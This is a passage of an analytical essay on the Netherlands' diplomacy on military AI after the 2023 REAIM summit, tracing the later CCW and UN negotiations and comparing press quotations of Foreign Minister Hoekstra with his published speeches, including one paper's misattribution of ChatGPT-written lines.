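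Hoekstra and Ollongren defended the broad approach in their answers to Hammelburg, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66)* (2023). They pointed out that the United States and China, the most important investors in the field, had joined the Call, and wrote that they very much doubted that a treaty on autonomous weapons could be effective without the great military powers. Their letter of June 2023, the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), called a broad global dialogue essential for effective regulation later.

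Lamberth and Scharre give the ministers some support, since they find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, and have kept to informal limits on missile exports. States comply mostly because they fear that others will answer a violation in kind. This makes the Call's non-binding status less important, but it strengthens Dorsey's complaint about the word "responsible". A rival can respond to a violation only if it can recognise one, and the Call sets no limit that a state could be seen to break.

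The ban on anti-personnel landmines is a test of the ministers' other argument. Most states have joined it since 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have not. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* notes that several eastern European countries have moved to withdraw or are considering it, and concludes that a weapon's usefulness can override humanitarian limits. Russia's absence evidently mattered to its neighbours. Still, the treaty kept these mines out of many armies for more than two decades, so a treaty without the great powers can achieve something.

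### After The Hague

In his closing speech, Hoekstra thanked the United States for working on "norms and principles". The American declaration called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over AI weapons. Human Rights Watch challenged the Americans to define "appropriate" and start negotiating binding law instead. More than fifty states eventually endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia did not.

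At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. The Global Commission published its report in September 2025, more than two and a half years after Hoekstra announced the plan for it. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

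Support at the UN looked stronger at first. In November 2023 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Boulanin. The United States voted in favour, on condition that the text named the CCW talks as the main forum. The Netherlands and South Korea later took the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly, and states discussed it at the UN in June 2026.

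The CCW held its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported binding rules on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But all 128 parties had to agree, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The conference settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Mills, the target date is 2028, and the United States, Israel and Russia oppose a binding treaty.

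The cabinet had sought broad support first and expected rules to follow. By 2026 the REAIM process had lost the two countries whose support the ministers had stressed most, and the CCW, which includes all the great powers, had still not begun to negotiate. The ministers were right that the great powers would be hard to bind, but nearly four years of dialogue had not made those powers more willing to accept rules. States that want a treaty could still pursue one through the General Assembly, which, as Boulanin points out, does not need consensus. The CCW adopted the laser ban in 1995 because Washington dropped its opposition weeks before the conference, but neither Washington nor Moscow did the same in 2026.

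## How the press reported and quoted the speeches

Journalists quoted Hoekstra mostly from briefings he gave them before the summit and from the opening address. The government issued a press release with a new quotation when the summit ended. The press barely reported the two speeches of the second day, in which he compared AI with blinding lasers and admitted how little ministers knew.

### Lines from the briefings

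AFP reported that Hoekstra met a small group of journalists on Thursday 9 February 2023. He called the summit a "key shaping moment" for military AI and said that humans, with all their flaws, should take part in decisions about life and death. He also compared the subject to ChatGPT, which had good uses although students had cheated with it. Hong Kong's South China Morning Post soon ran the story with the word "Slaughterbots?" in its headline, which came from the title of a summit session, not from Hoekstra.

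He also briefed foreign correspondents, possibly at the same meeting. The article Rappler carried the week of the summit quotes him as saying that responsible military AI was "an idea for which the time has come". It also quotes him as saying that governments were entering a field "that we do not know" and for which they had no "guidelines, rules, frameworks, or agreements". Gizmodo credits the second quotation to Reuters, so Rappler's article is probably a Reuters story.

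Gizmodo, writing a week later, placed the remark at "the start of the summit". Rappler's dating, "in the run-up to the event", is more reliable because Rappler published its article while delegations were still "set to attend". More seriously, Gizmodo changed the substance of the remark, writing that Hoekstra wanted to define AI weapons and make them safer, on the assumption that nations would inevitably pursue autonomous warfare. Rappler reported him saying that the summit would not replace the CCW talks on autonomous weapons and would look at other aspects of military AI, such as speeding up decisions or identifying legitimate targets. Gizmodo may have used a different Reuters story, but Hoekstra did not state that assumption in any of the three speeches.

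Courthouse News covered the end of the summit, but its only quotation from Hoekstra came from a briefing: "The Hague is the historical city of peace and justice." The reporter also gave a longer history of arms control than Hoekstra did, going back to ancient Greece and including a church ban on crossbows in 1139 (except against non-Christians) and a Franco-German ban on poison bullets in 1675.

The briefing lines were probably widely quoted because they were short and quotable, and news agencies had published them before the summit opened. But they gave readers a slightly different impression of Hoekstra than his speeches did, because his demand on 9 February that humans take part in decisions was firmer than anything he said on stage.

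### AFP at the opening

The fullest news report of the opening address is AFP's *Dutch forum takes aim at 'worrying' AI uses in war* (2023), published the same day. AFP led with the call for definitions, but its first sentence refers to defining how armies can use AI in war, while Hoekstra had made the more basic request to define the technologies themselves. AFP quoted his two questions, what AI is and who is responsible for its actions, almost word for word.

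The missile example was also quoted nearly intact, but AFP ended the quotation too early. Its version stops after AI's potential to destroy in seconds, "and that's worrying", and the headline used the word "worrying". In the government's published text, Hoekstra's sentence continues after a colon with the reason, his point about prudence and nuclear escalation. Without that reason, AFP's readers could easily suppose that he was worried about destructive power, which missiles have without AI.

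The Brussels Times' *International conference on the use of AI in the military opens* has the same passages in slightly different English, and stops at the same word. The newspaper may have translated a French or Dutch version of the AFP story back into English. This is a guess, but it would explain why "a split second" became "a fraction of a second". If so, The Brussels Times is not an independent source for what Hoekstra said.

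### ChatGPT's words under Hoekstra's name

The Times of India attributed to Hoekstra the three sentences that ChatGPT had generated for the opening address, and did not mention the chatbot. It also inserted a sentence of Hoekstra's own, the comparison with nuclear technology, between the second and the third. It presented all four as a single quotation, in an order that does not match the published speech.

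Hoekstra's stunt depended on listeners taking the three opening sentences for his own, and at least one newspaper did so even after he had explained it. The government's published text makes this mistake easy because it prints the sentences at the top without quotation marks and explains them only afterwards, so someone who copied just the first lines would get the attribution wrong. The newspaper's reporter had probably been at the summit, though, since the article quotes an expert who spoke to the newspaper "on the sidelines".

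The next day, HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, correctly credited the sentences to ChatGPT in a note at the bottom of a page about one of its researchers.

The Hindu's *World’s first global summit on Responsible AI in the Military kicks off* (2023) avoided the problem by starting its quotation later in the speech, at "AI might soon exceed our combined knowledge". It then joined separate passages without marking the gaps. This is a much smaller fault, because the words and their order are Hoekstra's.

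### Published words and spoken words

Several other quotations differ from the published opening address.

| Published text | Press version | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| "It's been estimated" | "It has been established" | The Times of India |
| "in the most gruesome way" | "in the most brutal way" | AFP, The Brussels Times |
| "international humanitarian law" | "international human laws" | The Times of India |
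| "international humanitarian law" | "humanitarian law" | AFP |
| "within seconds" | "in seconds" | AFP, The Brussels Times |

Only the first of these changes matters much. Hoekstra reported an estimate that AI was as groundbreaking as nuclear technology, without saying whose estimate it was. The Times of India version wrongly has "established", which presents an anonymous opinion as fact. Both The Hindu and the Government of the Netherlands transcript of the summit's wrap-up video quote him as saying "It has been estimated". The Times of India may not have made the error, because its article circulates in a repost with obvious typing errors, and whoever copied it could have changed the word. A copying error is a less likely explanation for the misplaced sentence.

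In the published address, "AI is everywhere" leads into a sentence about children's phones, where ChatGPT is "their new best friend" for homework. AFP's report quoted Hoekstra as going straight from "AI is everywhere" to "it's changing the way we live", without marking an omission. The video also lacks the sentence about phones. The video's editors may have cut it, or Hoekstra may have skipped it on stage. If he skipped it, AFP quoted him correctly and the published text is the less accurate record of what he said.

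In the published text, Hoekstra calls Russia's violations of the law in Ukraine "gruesome", and The Times of India quotes the same word. AFP and The Brussels Times both have "brutal", but they probably count as one source. AFP made small errors elsewhere, such as "common grounds" for "common ground", and its story of 9 February contains a quotation that begins "It is not be something". Its reporters may have been working from hurried notes, and "brutal" is the more obvious word to write down from memory. A second reporter is unlikely to have chosen "gruesome" by chance, so Hoekstra probably said it, unless The Times of India took it from the published text.

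In the closing speech, Hoekstra recalled an earlier remark about poetry, which has still not been found. It is not in Hoekstra's published speech at the round table, and no report of the opening mentions it.

In a letter to the Tweede Kamer on 23 June 2023, the ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that Hoekstra's opening address had underlined how numerous ("legio") the military applications of AI were. The published address contains no such statement. The closest passage is a brief reference to the technology's "full scope, from drone swarms to intel and surveillance". The letter next describes a fictional film, shown during the plenary sessions, in which AI analysed data and gathered intelligence, and the ministers may have blended the speech with the film. They left out almost all of Hoekstra's argument, including the mention of ChatGPT, the nuclear comparison and the case for acting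 before the damage was done.

Full recordings should settle most of this. The ministers wrote that all the plenary sessions were still on YouTube, and HCSS linked to a recording of the whole first day. The wrap-up video contains only two short clips of Hoekstra, so the sentence about phones, the choice between "gruesome" and "brutal", and the remark about poetry remain unresolved.

### What readers did not learn

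AFP, Rappler, Gizmodo, Courthouse News, The Brussels Times and The Times of India all left out Hoekstra's comparison with blinding lasers. He made it in a closed meeting, so reporters could have known of it only from the published text.

Hoekstra first admitted politicians' ignorance of AI to the ministers, but he repeated the admission in the closing speech, in front of everyone. Courthouse News quoted Bonnie Jenkins, an American under-secretary of state, from the same closing session but did not mention that Hoekstra had just said politicians knew less about AI than anyone else present. The closest the press came to reporting this was his line from the briefing about a field "that we do not know". There he attributed the ignorance to everybody, whereas in the speech he attributed it to the people who would have to make the rules.

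None of the six outlets quoted any of the historical argument, although it was the core of the address and every journalist at the opening had access to it. They left out the claim that AI had not yet been "unleashed on the battlefield", as well as the line from Kissinger and Schmidt about the compulsion to act first.

AFP and The Times of India reversed part of Hoekstra's argument. AFP reported that the summit was a first step towards an agreement similar to those on chemical and nuclear weapons, and The Times of India wrote that the aim was an agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hoekstra had mentioned such treaties as examples of rules that came after the harm, and his government had no plan to negotiate one in The Hague. Rappler was more careful, calling an arms treaty on AI a distant possibility and explaining that leading nations were reluctant to accept limits for fear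 of putting themselves at a disadvantage. That reluctance is the main obstacle to what Hoekstra wanted, and he barely mentioned it in his speeches.

The press missed an opportunity by staying silent about the battlefield claim, especially AFP, whose own reporter had heard Hoekstra contradict it six days earlier. The German newspaper Tagesspiegel came closer to correcting him, though the opening paragraphs of its article, reprinted in HCSS's *Tim Sweijs*, do not name him. Its reporter, Maximilian Henning, wrote that speakers at the summit had often stressed that military AI had already arrived. Sweijs, the research director of HCSS, told Henning of reports that drones had acted autonomously in the Libyan civil war, and said that air-defence systems with limited autonomy had existed for more than fifty years.

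By the evening of 16 February, coverage focused on the Call to Action. The Reuters story in South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, opens with the countries that had signed and then turns to the critics. *REAIM summit over 60 nations agree to a joint call to action* took its Hoekstra quote from the Government of the Netherlands' press release, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), in which he said the summit had "clearly established the urgent nature of this subject". The release omits his reasons for urgency. It gives more space to Ollongren, who praised AI for allowing "faster, better-informed decisions", although that speed had worried Hoekstra the day before.

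The Dutch embassy in Seoul invited Korean journalists, business leaders and cyber security experts to watch the opening session live. Kang (2023), in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*, covered the gathering for The Korea Times but quoted the ambassador, Joanne Doornewaard, rather than the opening address. Hoekstra appears only in a photo caption. Most of the article is about Park Jin, who linked the subject to the threat from North Korea. Kang also presented the summit as a product of the partnership that the Netherlands and South Korea had agreed the previous November. Doornewaard said this cooperation had gone "somewhat under the radar".

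Dutch coverage is harder to find. No reports of the speeches have been found from the broadcaster NOS, the newspapers NRC, de Volkskrant and Trouw, or the Korean news agency Yonhap. Paywalls and incomplete archives may partly explain this.

Scholars seem to have passed over the speeches as well. Lawyers and policy researchers wrote about the Call to Action and the American declaration, understandably, since governments endorsed those texts and did not have to endorse the speeches. But this meant that specialists did not scrutinize Hoekstra's account of arms control history, including the laser ban.
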